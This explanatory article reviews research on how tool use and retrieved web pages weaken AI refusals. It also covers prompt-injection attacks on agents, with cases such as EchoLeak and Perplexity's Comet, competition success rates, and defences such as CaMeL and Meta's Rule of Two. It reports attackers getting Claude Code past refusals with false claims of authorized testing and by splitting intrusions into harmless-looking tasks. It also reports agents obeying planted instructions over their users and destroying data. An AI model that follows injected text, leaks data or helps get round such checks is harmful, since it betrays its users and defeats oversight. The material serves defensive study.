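The safety prompts recovered about a third of the lost refusals on XSTest and half on SafeArena, but they rarely restored the original level. Developers still have good reason to add two such sentences to a system prompt, provided that the agent doesn't start refusing harmless requests, which would need a separate test.

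Refusals fell less in larger models, so results from small models may not carry over to the systems most people use. Yu and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Without Wikipedia access, all four refused at least 99% of the XSTest requests. With it, the smallest refused 68% and the largest 94%. The gap between refusal rates with and without access shrank from 31 percentage points in the smallest model to 6 in the largest. On SafeArena it shrank from 58 points to 21. The gap remained at every size, as the researchers stress, but someone who saw only the small models' results would expect a much larger one in big models.

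Operator, an OpenAI product that worked in a web browser, refused 79% of the XSTest requests, compared with 97% for a model without tools. Operator used a model trained specially to control a computer, so the difference could come from that training as well as from the tools.

### Separating the page from the act of fetching it

In these experiments, each agent chose its own searches, so its instructions, the pages it read and when it read them all varied together. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) controlled these factors in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* by giving the model a specific page.

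The researchers started with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. For each request, they looked for real web pages on the subject at five levels of helpfulness to a wrongdoer, from pages that opposed the act, such as safety warnings, to pages that supplied the requested material. They collected 1,405 unmodified pages and saved the text so that every model would read the same version.

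Eight open-weight models, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, then responded to the requests under four conditions. GPT-4o graded each response from 1 to 5, where 1 means full refusal, 3 means engaging with the request without proper caution, and 5 means full compliance.

| Condition | What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The page's text and the request in one message, with no tool | 2.47 |
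| DEFER | An instruction to fetch the page, then the request in the next message | 2.44 |
| Agent | The link and the request together, with a tool to fetch the page | 2.66 |

The share of answers that scored 3 or more rose from 28.7% in the control condition to 47.1% in the agent condition. Pasting the page into the message, without a tool, raised the average score by 0.67 points, more than three quarters of the 0.86-point rise with the agent.

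Pages that opposed the harmful act also made the models more compliant. With these pages, the average score in the agent condition was 2.25, 25% above the control score of 1.80. Nawal and colleagues call this the "Safe Source Paradox". In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat but wrote one after reading an emergency-planning page that contained only advice on evacuating and reporting.

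The 25% figure is a relative increase in an average score, not a 25-point rise in the share of harmful answers. The scale starts at 1, and the percentage would be different if it started at 0. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, and Gemma's score fell slightly. More helpful pages generally had a larger effect, with an average score of 2.91 for those that supplied what the request asked for. A filter that removed dangerous pages and kept warnings would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

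If the warning pages contain little harmful information, most of what appears in the answers must come from somewhere else. Nawal and colleagues studied cases in which a warning page had increased the harm score of answers from two Qwen models. Between 88% and 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. The researchers also compared 25 of the answers with what the same model wrote without a page after they removed its tendency to refuse. Most of the 25 were closer in vocabulary to that text than to the warning page. This suggests that the page made the model less likely to withhold information it had already learned.

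The researchers also replaced the words that named the harmful subject on each warning page, but kept the page's cautionary message. For the smaller Qwen model, the probability of starting the answer with a typical refusal word was 0.83 without a page, 0.18 with the original warning page, and 0.65 with the harmful terms replaced. The recovery to 0.65 is more informative than the initial drop, which was expected because the researchers had selected cases in which the page raised the harm score. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports 50 such cases per model for this test but elsewhere counts only 26 and 28 in the same pools of 100 requests.

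### Does the phrase "based on the content" explain the effect?

Unlike the control prompt, prompts with a page also included an instruction to answer based on the page's content or on the information above. This wording assumes that the model will answer, so higher scores might be due to the instruction as much as to the page.

Nawal and colleagues kept the harmful request, the fetching tool and the phrase, but replaced the page with one on an unrelated subject. The average score fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the 1.80 for the request alone. Many of the replacement pages were about other forbidden activities, such as making drugs or hacking cash machines. The phrase, the act of fetching and the presence of criminal material did not raise the average unless the page was about the subject of the request.

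However, the phrase "based on the content" could still matter when the page is relevant. If the page is about something else, the phrase gives a model an easy reason not to answer, but with a relevant page it might encourage the model to answer. Testing this would require a relevant page followed by the request without the phrase, and none of the conditions included that combination.

In an indirect test of whether the wording matters, six models fetched an article about bicycles and then received the harmful request without the phrase. Their average score was about 1.7, almost the same as when they fetched irrelevant pages and received the request with the phrase. The wording seems to make little difference when the page is irrelevant. Relevance is clearly necessary for most of the effect, but the experiments can't separate the effect of relevance alone from that of relevance combined with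 an instruction to use the page.

This affects the explanation more than the practical risk. Developers of search products normally instruct the model to use the results it finds, so users may face the combined effect of the results and the instruction, however much each contributes.

### Fetching first and asking later

Comparing the DEFER and agent conditions tests whether fetching a page for a harmful task commits a model to that task. In the agent condition, the model sees the harmful request, fetches the page and then answers. In DEFER, it fetches the page before it knows what the user wants. Both conditions use the same page and tool.

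Separating the steps lowered the average harm score from 2.66 to 2.44, with reductions in seven of the eight models. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to "commitment bias", meaning that a model that has already acted on a request is less likely to refuse it. DEFER also adds an extra message, which might help the model refuse. To check this, the researchers put a harmless greeting before the usual agent prompt. The greeting produced only about a third of DEFER's reduction, so the extra message is not the main reason DEFER works.

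The agent's instructions may have strengthened the effect, because they told the model to fetch the page first whenever a user supplied a link. A model that followed them could not refuse before fetching. An agent with more freedom could decline at once, as some did in another test where fetching was optional and the user supplied no link. In that test, Qwen2.5-3B still tried to fetch a page for 85.1% of the harmful requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 26.7% and OpenAI's o4-mini for 1.4%.

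Separating the steps appears to have little downside. Seven models answered 85% of harmless trivia questions correctly with DEFER, compared with 68.5% when they had to fetch and answer in one turn. But DEFER removed only about a quarter of the increase in harm. It also suits products in which the user supplies a link or document, rather than agents that have to search for their own sources, because those agents need the question before they can search.

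Commercial models showed the same pattern more weakly. With the warning pages and without copyright requests, the harm score rose by 0.09 points for GPT-4 and 0.07 for both o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.45 for the open-weight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, and its score rose by 0.61. Separating the steps helped five of the six commercial models tested but made DeepSeek-V3 worse. All of these are older models, and a difference of less than a tenth of a point on an AI judge's scale could matter little in practice. Human graders agreed well with GPT-4o, but Nawal and colleagues advise using GPT-4o's scores to compare conditions, not as exact measures of harm.

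### Newer models with image tools

Evidence on newer commercial models comes from tests with images. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that can read images, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that were current in spring 2026. The researchers work at the chip company NVIDIA and at MIT, so their tests are an outside check on those three companies.

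Each test paired a picture with a harmful request about it, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to pick pockets. The models answered 7,937 of these pairs, first without tools and then with four tools they could use without limit. The tools could enlarge part of the image, label its contents, read text in it, or run code on it. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was safe, and counted an answer with an appropriate warning as safe even if it wasn't a refusal.

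With tools, the average share of requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points. All 11 models did worse on all three sets of requests. The table gives the averages for six of the models.

| Model | Failures without tools | Failures with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
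| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

These changes are smaller than many of those in the studies of small models, but they are consistent. They are also net changes. On one set of requests, Claude Opus 4.6 with tools failed on 228 that it had handled safely without them, and safely handled 96 that it had failed on without them. Tool use seems to make the model's decisions less stable as well as less safe.

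The researchers built the agents themselves, so they also compared Gemini 3 Flash with Google's own version of the model that uses tools to work with images. The failure rate rose from 33.1% to 48.2%, a larger increase than for any of the 11 models in the main test. The researchers couldn't control that system's tools, which makes the cause harder to identify, but the result shows that the problem isn't limited to their software.

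Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets lost among the tool results, an effect they call "context dilution". Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures to refuse were close to zero when it called no tool and became more common as it made more calls. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that recognises a harmful request can refuse before calling any tool. The requests that lead to many calls may therefore be those the model was already more willing to answer.

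A second experiment repeated the original image and request just before the final answer, without mentioning safety. This reduced failures by 7.6% on average. That fits with dilution, but the experiment also discarded the model's first answer, turned off the tools and asked again, which could also explain the drop. In Nawal and colleagues' study, an extra message alone slightly lowered the harm score, and Takehi and colleagues did not run a similar check. Repeating the request may still be an easy way for developers to reduce failures, even if the reason it works is uncertain.

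They also propose that describing what the tools found draws the model's attention away from safety. Refusals began with a description of the image 52.3% of the time with tools, compared with about 19% without them. This shows a change in how models write their refusals, but doesn't establish that the same change makes them fail to refuse.

### Which explanation fits best?

The explanations have different implications for developers. If refusal training covers too little tool use, developers need to include more tool use in that training. If models become committed to tasks, checking the request again before the final answer would help. If relevant text is enough to prompt an answer, checking what a page says will miss part of the problem, because warnings can have the same effect as instructions.

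Developers designed much of today's refusal training for models that answer from memory. A model trained this way learns to refuse harmful questions in writing, but may not do so when the same question arrives with tool instructions and search results. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from KU Leuven, supports this idea. It reports that models with tools still carry much of the information that a request is harmful, but turn it into a refusal at a different threshold. Small changes to the input or to the model's internal state also disrupt those refusals more easily. Much of the difference appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to use it.

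Unfamiliar formatting alone doesn't explain the results with irrelevant pages. Nawal and colleagues' models used a tool and received its output, yet their average harm score stayed near the level for the request alone. The two findings are hard to reconcile. The KU Leuven researchers looked at how models reach a refusal as well as at the answers, so a tool might make refusals more fragile without changing the average answer until something relevant appears, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. A more direct test would be to add refusals during tool use to a model's training and measure whether the gap closes. Neither Nawal and colleagues nor Takehi and colleagues did this.

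Commitment to a task has clearer experimental support but a smaller measured effect. Fetching the page before the request arrived removed 0.22 of the 0.86 points the agent had gained. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that instructions to search and summarise lead a model to treat a request as a job to complete rather than evaluate. Their safety prompts restored some refusals, which fits this suggestion, but such prompts would probably increase refusals under any of the explanations.

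For web pages, the best-supported explanation is that relevant text weakens refusals. Such text raised harm scores even without a tool, and replacing the page with an irrelevant one removed almost the whole effect. This fits with Yu and colleagues' finding that a single document causes most of the damage. A page about bomb threats may make the model more likely to draw on related knowledge, while the request to use that page makes it more likely to answer. The detailed evidence comes from only two models in one family.

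Relevance explains less of the result for images. A model sees the picture with or without tools, but it refuses more often without them. Takehi and colleagues also replaced the enlarging tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The failure rate was almost the same, at 34.2% with the fake tool and 34.0% with the real one, so the failures didn't require new information from that tool. This doesn't contradict the finding that irrelevant pages have little effect, because the original picture is still relevant to the request.

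The experiments suggest that working through a task with tools modestly reduces refusals, and that new text on the subject reduces them more, at least in small models. Both effects may occur because models are trained mainly on conversation.

### How much does this matter in current products?

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which Takehi and colleagues ran between February and May 2026. Larger Gemma models lost fewer refusals in Yu and colleagues' tests, so later models might do better. But tools still increased failures in Opus 4.7, so capability alone hasn't removed the problem. Developers may also have trained later models to refuse when using tools, which would make the older results a poor guide.

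The studies also mostly measured whether the model itself refuses, but a finished product can have other guardrails. Nawal and colleagues tested an open-weight safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, at several points. When it read only the request, it flagged 97.1% of a large sample of the harmful requests. Retrieval doesn't change the user's words, so an input classifier that recognises a harmful request in a chat should still recognise it when the model can search. But Karne found that classifiers, like the model, often miss requests in softer wording.

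Checking the page was less effective. The classifier flagged only 18.8% of the warning pages and 39.4% of the most enabling ones. When it read the page with a neutral request to summarise it, it flagged 35% of the combinations, compared with 86.1% when the request was openly harmful. The classifier was therefore responding mainly to the request, and it gave less protection when the user's intent wasn't visible.

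An output classifier reduced the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% for the agents, and from 24.6% to 3.6% for the same models without retrieval. But its false-positive rate was 21% to 25% for the agents, compared with 7% to 9% without retrieval. A company that relies on this filter to make up for weaker refusals could therefore have a search assistant that blocks far more legitimate answers than its chatbot does.

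## How can a web page or document give instructions to an AI agent?

A language model receives the developer's system prompt, the user's request and any web page the agent opens as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. This makes prompt injection possible, because anyone who can write on a page or send an email that the agent reads can include instructions for the model. Ordinary pages can make models refuse less, but someone who writes a prompt injection is trying to take control of the agent.

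### Why a model can confuse data with instructions

When a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's web page, the software around the model joins the system prompt, the request and the page's text into one input, with markers showing where each part begins. It then splits all of this, including the markers, into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a page's, but this is only a learned tendency. If someone has written on the page that the user also wants the booking details sent to another address, that text also affects the prediction and may change what the agent does next.

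Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, after SQL, the language many of them use for commands. A website might look up customers by joining its own command to whatever a visitor types into a search box. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then get the database to run it. To prevent this, the website can use a parameterised query, which has a blank for the visitor's text and sends that text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value to look up.

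In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection. A database handles instructions and data differently, but a model only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate could turn data into an instruction by hiding a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

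David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that they can't fully fix it in a language model, so they should limit what the model can do when an attacker confuses it.

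The argument explains why there is no guarantee that current models will ignore a page's instructions. We can't infer from it how often attacks succeed, because training can make a model much less likely to follow such instructions without making it impossible.

### From demonstrations to flaws in products

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues gave an early systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text for the AI system to retrieve and never interacts with the system directly. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built.

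Attackers had more to steal from workplace assistants. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a flaw discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024 let a phishing email make the assistant search the victim's inbox for sensitive information and put it in a link. The attacker received the information only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found an attack on Copilot that required no click from the victim, and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot could send sensitive details from the employee's emails and files to the attacker's server. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have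 had little reason to suspect anything.

Copilot had several guardrails against this. A classifier checked for prompt injections, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule blocked content from unapproved sites. The email got past the classifier because it looked like normal business correspondence, and the other two could also be bypassed.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had to do nothing. It also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts, which makes the assistant safer but may cause it to miss relevant information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Researchers demonstrated the attack, but Microsoft found no evidence that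 anyone had used it against customers, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known instance of prompt injection "being weaponized" to steal data from a production system.

Brave, a browser company, found a more basic weakness in Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reports that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. In an August 2025 demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion in which one comment contained hidden instructions. The attacker obtained the user's email address and a one-time login code, which were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

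Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data. This guardrail didn't help, because Comet's agent could open any site where the user was logged in and act there as the user. Perplexity made a first fix two days after Brave reported the flaw, but Brave found it incomplete. A later test suggested the fix worked, so Brave published its findings, but it later found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave was developing a competing AI assistant, so it had a commercial interest in the result. However, PPC Land reports that several research groups found serious flaws in Comet between August and October 2025.

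Researchers have kept finding such flaws. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, to bypass their guardrails in June 2026. The following month, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, within ten days.

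Criminals are trying the technique too. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The finding doesn't show how much money, if any, the attackers obtained.

### An email assistant with three abilities

An email assistant might read a user's new messages, search older ones for background and send replies. The user asks it to summarise the morning's mail and answer anything routine. One message from a stranger contains hidden instructions to find emails about the user's bank and forward them. The assistant opens the message, searches the inbox for those emails and forwards them. It has permission to read, search and send, so each action may not look unusual on its own.

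Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses a similar example to explain which combinations of abilities are dangerous. The rule builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta". It says that in any one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted text.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
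- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Removing any one of them breaks the attack on the email assistant, but each choice has a cost.

| What the developer removes | What happens to the attack | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text: the assistant reads mail only from approved senders | The stranger's instructions never reach the model | Help with mail from new contacts |
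| Private data: the assistant works in a test account with no real mail | The model may follow the instructions but finds nothing worth stealing | Most of what makes an email assistant useful |
| Free sending: the assistant writes only to approved recipients, or the user approves each draft | The model may collect the emails but cannot deliver them to the attacker | Fully automatic replies |

These limits work only if they are complete. Approved senders can forward a stranger's message or lose control of their accounts. Data can also leak without a "send email" tool. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could not send emails on its own, but data still escaped through the way its interface displayed answers. In Brave's demonstration, Comet sent out the stolen code by posting a reply on Reddit. An agent that can open a web address it wrote itself can put private information in the address. For a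 travel assistant, Meta therefore suggests allowing only addresses from trusted sources.

An attacker can also do harm without taking any data. In one simulated attack from a public competition, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The third property covers marking the message as read, because that changes something, but a read-only assistant could still leave the deadline out of its summary. Meta says its rule doesn't prevent misleading answers, which it considers a less serious result of prompt injection.

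Many people already give agents this kind of access. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI, in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to web browsers and 20% to financial accounts.

### How often do the attacks work?

The broadest public test is a competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 simulated tasks. In most tasks, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid what had happened. The agent's log might still show the action, but few users would read a long log to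 check.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on several families of models. The number of successes rose steadily throughout the competition, with no sign that the participants were running out of attacks that worked.

Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as estimates of how often real attacks succeed. The competition also wasn't fully independent of the developers, because staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

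Gray Swan and its partners later built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across models. Anthropic published results from it in the Claude Opus 5 system card in July 2026. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | Up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
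| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional guardrails and other companies' models through public interfaces that may have included them. Extra filters are therefore unlikely to explain why Anthropic's models did better on this test. But Anthropic reported the results itself and helped build the benchmark with other developers.

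The choice of attacks greatly affects these rates. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that used only very strong attacks, they succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The competition's average includes all the failed attacks, most of which a benchmark of proven attacks leaves out.

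Anthropic also tested its models against attackers that refine their methods, in coding, web browsing and computer use (where the agent clicks and types on a graphical screen). The models could reason before acting in every test. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

| Setting and attempts per scenario | Model | Without extra guardrails | With extra guardrails |
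|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

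The extra guardrails for coding and computer use were probes that check tool results for injected instructions. The browser tests used "auto mode", which combines these probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions. The attacks and the number of attempts also differed, so the browser rates aren't directly comparable with the others, though they look worse without guardrails and better with them.

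The zero for Opus 5 does not yet show that browser-based prompt injection is solved, a possibility The Decoder raised in response to the result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the true share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within ten attempts could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The test also covered only one company's product, under conditions that company set, and Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly. In the coding test, the attacking software had trained against earlier models, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

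Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, even without the outer guardrails. Greater capability alone doesn't explain the improvement. Without those guardrails, Mythos 5 failed on 29.7% of browser attempts, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between capability and resistance.

Companies are still hard to compare because they publish different things. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reported one for GPT-5.5, using known attacks on connected services, and Google reported none for its Gemini 3 models. Meta reported results on a public set of 97 tasks.

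Copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same text, so an attacker can test many malicious emails on their own account and send everyone the one that works. That email may then succeed on a larger share of users than the average success rate suggests.

### What the defences do and what they cost

One defence is to train the model to ignore instructions in what it reads. To find attacks on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI trained a second model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack worked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this attacking model sends a proposed injection to a simulator. The simulator returns a full record of how the agent would respond, including reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again.

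In one successful attack, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks like this. The training doesn't interrupt the user, but OpenAI has to repeat it as attackers adapt and can't train on attacks that nobody has found. The company did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

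Classifiers and probes add a check outside the model's judgment. Anthropic says the two layers of auto mode fail independently because one checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. Confirming this would require each layer's miss rate, but the browser results include only the combined figure.

Classifiers and probes helped less in other tests. VentureBeat reported that in the computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, additional guardrails lowered the rate at which attacks succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. On coding tasks, probes lowered the share of attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 only slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%.

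A check can also come too late. Manus, a popular AI agent, had a guardrail that warned users about malicious instructions in their email. TechRadar reports that researchers at Salt Labs got the agent to run code from an email before the warning appeared, though the flaw has since been fixed. David C also warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. He recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

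OpenAI's agents ask the user to confirm steps such as purchases, which lets a person stop a serious action before the model takes it. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas also launched with a "Watch Mode" to keep users aware of what the agent was doing on sensitive sites. Confirmation takes time and attention, and Meta notes that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Permission prompts in coding tools have the same problem. Confirmation also can't stop a leak that involves no step the product treats as serious, as with EchoLeak.

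A developer can instead give the agent less access. In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent works without being logged in to the user's accounts, so a hostile page has much less to exploit, but the agent can't do anything that requires a login. David C recommends a broader principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be able to do only what its owner would let that stranger do.

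Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to change its abilities during a session. An agent can search the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Anything it picked up on the web may still influence it, but it can't send private data out. When a task needs all three abilities at once, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. The rule suits some useful agents poorly, especially those that run in the background when nobody is available to approve their actions.

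CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each action against fixed rules. David C lists the 2025 CaMeL paper among the first major publications on reducing prompt injection through design.

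Suppose the user asks an assistant to send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to everyone who attended. The program finds the minutes, gets the attendees' addresses and sends the file. Hidden text in the minutes can't add a step that searches for bank statements, but it might still cause the second model to list the attacker's address as an attendee's. The software therefore has to check the recipients before it sends the file.

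This makes the agent less flexible. A request to "do whatever my landlord's email asks" doesn't fit the design well, because the agent can't plan its actions until it has read the email. Developers also have to write the rules, and strict rules make the agent ask the user for approval more often.

### Can developers solve the problem?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to scams that target people, which society reduces but never eliminates. The company plans to find new attacks before criminals do and block them quickly, so that successful attacks become rarer and more expensive.

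David C also doubts that a full solution is possible, but he focuses more on what happens when an attack succeeds. He recommends limits that don't depend on a language model's judgment, and says that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. A limit on where an assistant can send data works however cleverly an attacker words an email, as long as the developer has blocked every other route for the data to leave. A low attack success rate in testing gives less assurance, because the next attacker may use a method that the test didn't include.

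The case against strict limits is that they remove much of what people want from agents. An assistant that can't read strangers' emails or reply without approval saves less time, and competitors may offer one that can do both. Better training lowers the risk without removing these abilities, as the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests. Training also helps against attacks that strict limits don't prevent, such as an email that distorts a summary.

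The two approaches can work together, and OpenAI recommends both. Its guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to limit what agents may do, because a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent is allowed to take. A low attack success rate may be enough for an agent that only reads public pages and has no access to accounts. An agent that can read someone's email or spend their money needs firm limits as well, because a single successful attack could do serious harm that is hard to reverse.

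Companies may add those limits only after serious losses. SQL injection was publicly known in the 1990s, and programmers had a reliable fix, but David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases without adequate protection. He warns that, as companies build language models into most of their software, prompt injection could follow the same course.

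## What happens to guardrails when a model can write and run code?

A coding agent can do harm with everyday programming commands, such as those that delete a database, copy files to another server or check whether a password works. Guardrails often can't distinguish legitimate use from harmful use by the command alone. In 2025, attackers used a released coding tool for extortion and espionage. Agents have also destroyed data during ordinary jobs, with no attacker involved.

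### What a coding agent can reach

A coding agent such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor often runs on a programmer's own computer, with that programmer's access rights. It can read the project's files and, unless something blocks it, much of the rest of the disk. Programmers often leave credentials there, such as passwords and tokens (strings of characters that let a program log in), which may give access to cloud accounts and databases unrelated to the task. The agent can also install packages of other people's software from public registries, and installing a package can run whatever code its author included. With network access, the agent can send data to outside servers.

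*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, lists the limits that Claude Code placed on this access. The tool could write only to the folder where the user started it and that folder's subfolders. It asked for permission before running commands, editing files or reading outside that folder. An optional sandbox isolated its commands from other files and the network.

Permission checks usually judge one action at a time, so they can miss harm that results from several actions together. An agent might open a settings file, copy part of it into a bug report and post the report on a public site. Each step is normal in software work, but together they publish a password if the copied text contains one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each proposed action to the earlier steps and shows their combined consequences.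 Even a reviewer who sees the whole series may not know who owns a server the agent is testing or whether the user has permission to test it.

### Attackers who posed as security testers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to release it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code looked for vulnerable systems, helped the attacker break in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen records. It also analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

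The attacker had given Claude Code a file of standing instructions claiming that the work was authorized security testing. Anthropic's reconstruction of the sessions indicates that the attacker had also turned off permission prompts. Leaving them on would have made little difference, because they protect a user from the agent's mistakes, and here the user was the attacker. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

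In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

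The operators got past Claude's refusal training by falsely claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks for separate copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the copies did not receive the context that would have revealed its purpose, so checking each request separately would have blocked little.

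Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, which no person could do by hand. The company spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations. Monitoring worked, but only after the attackers had broken into some of those organizations.

### How much of the espionage did the model do?

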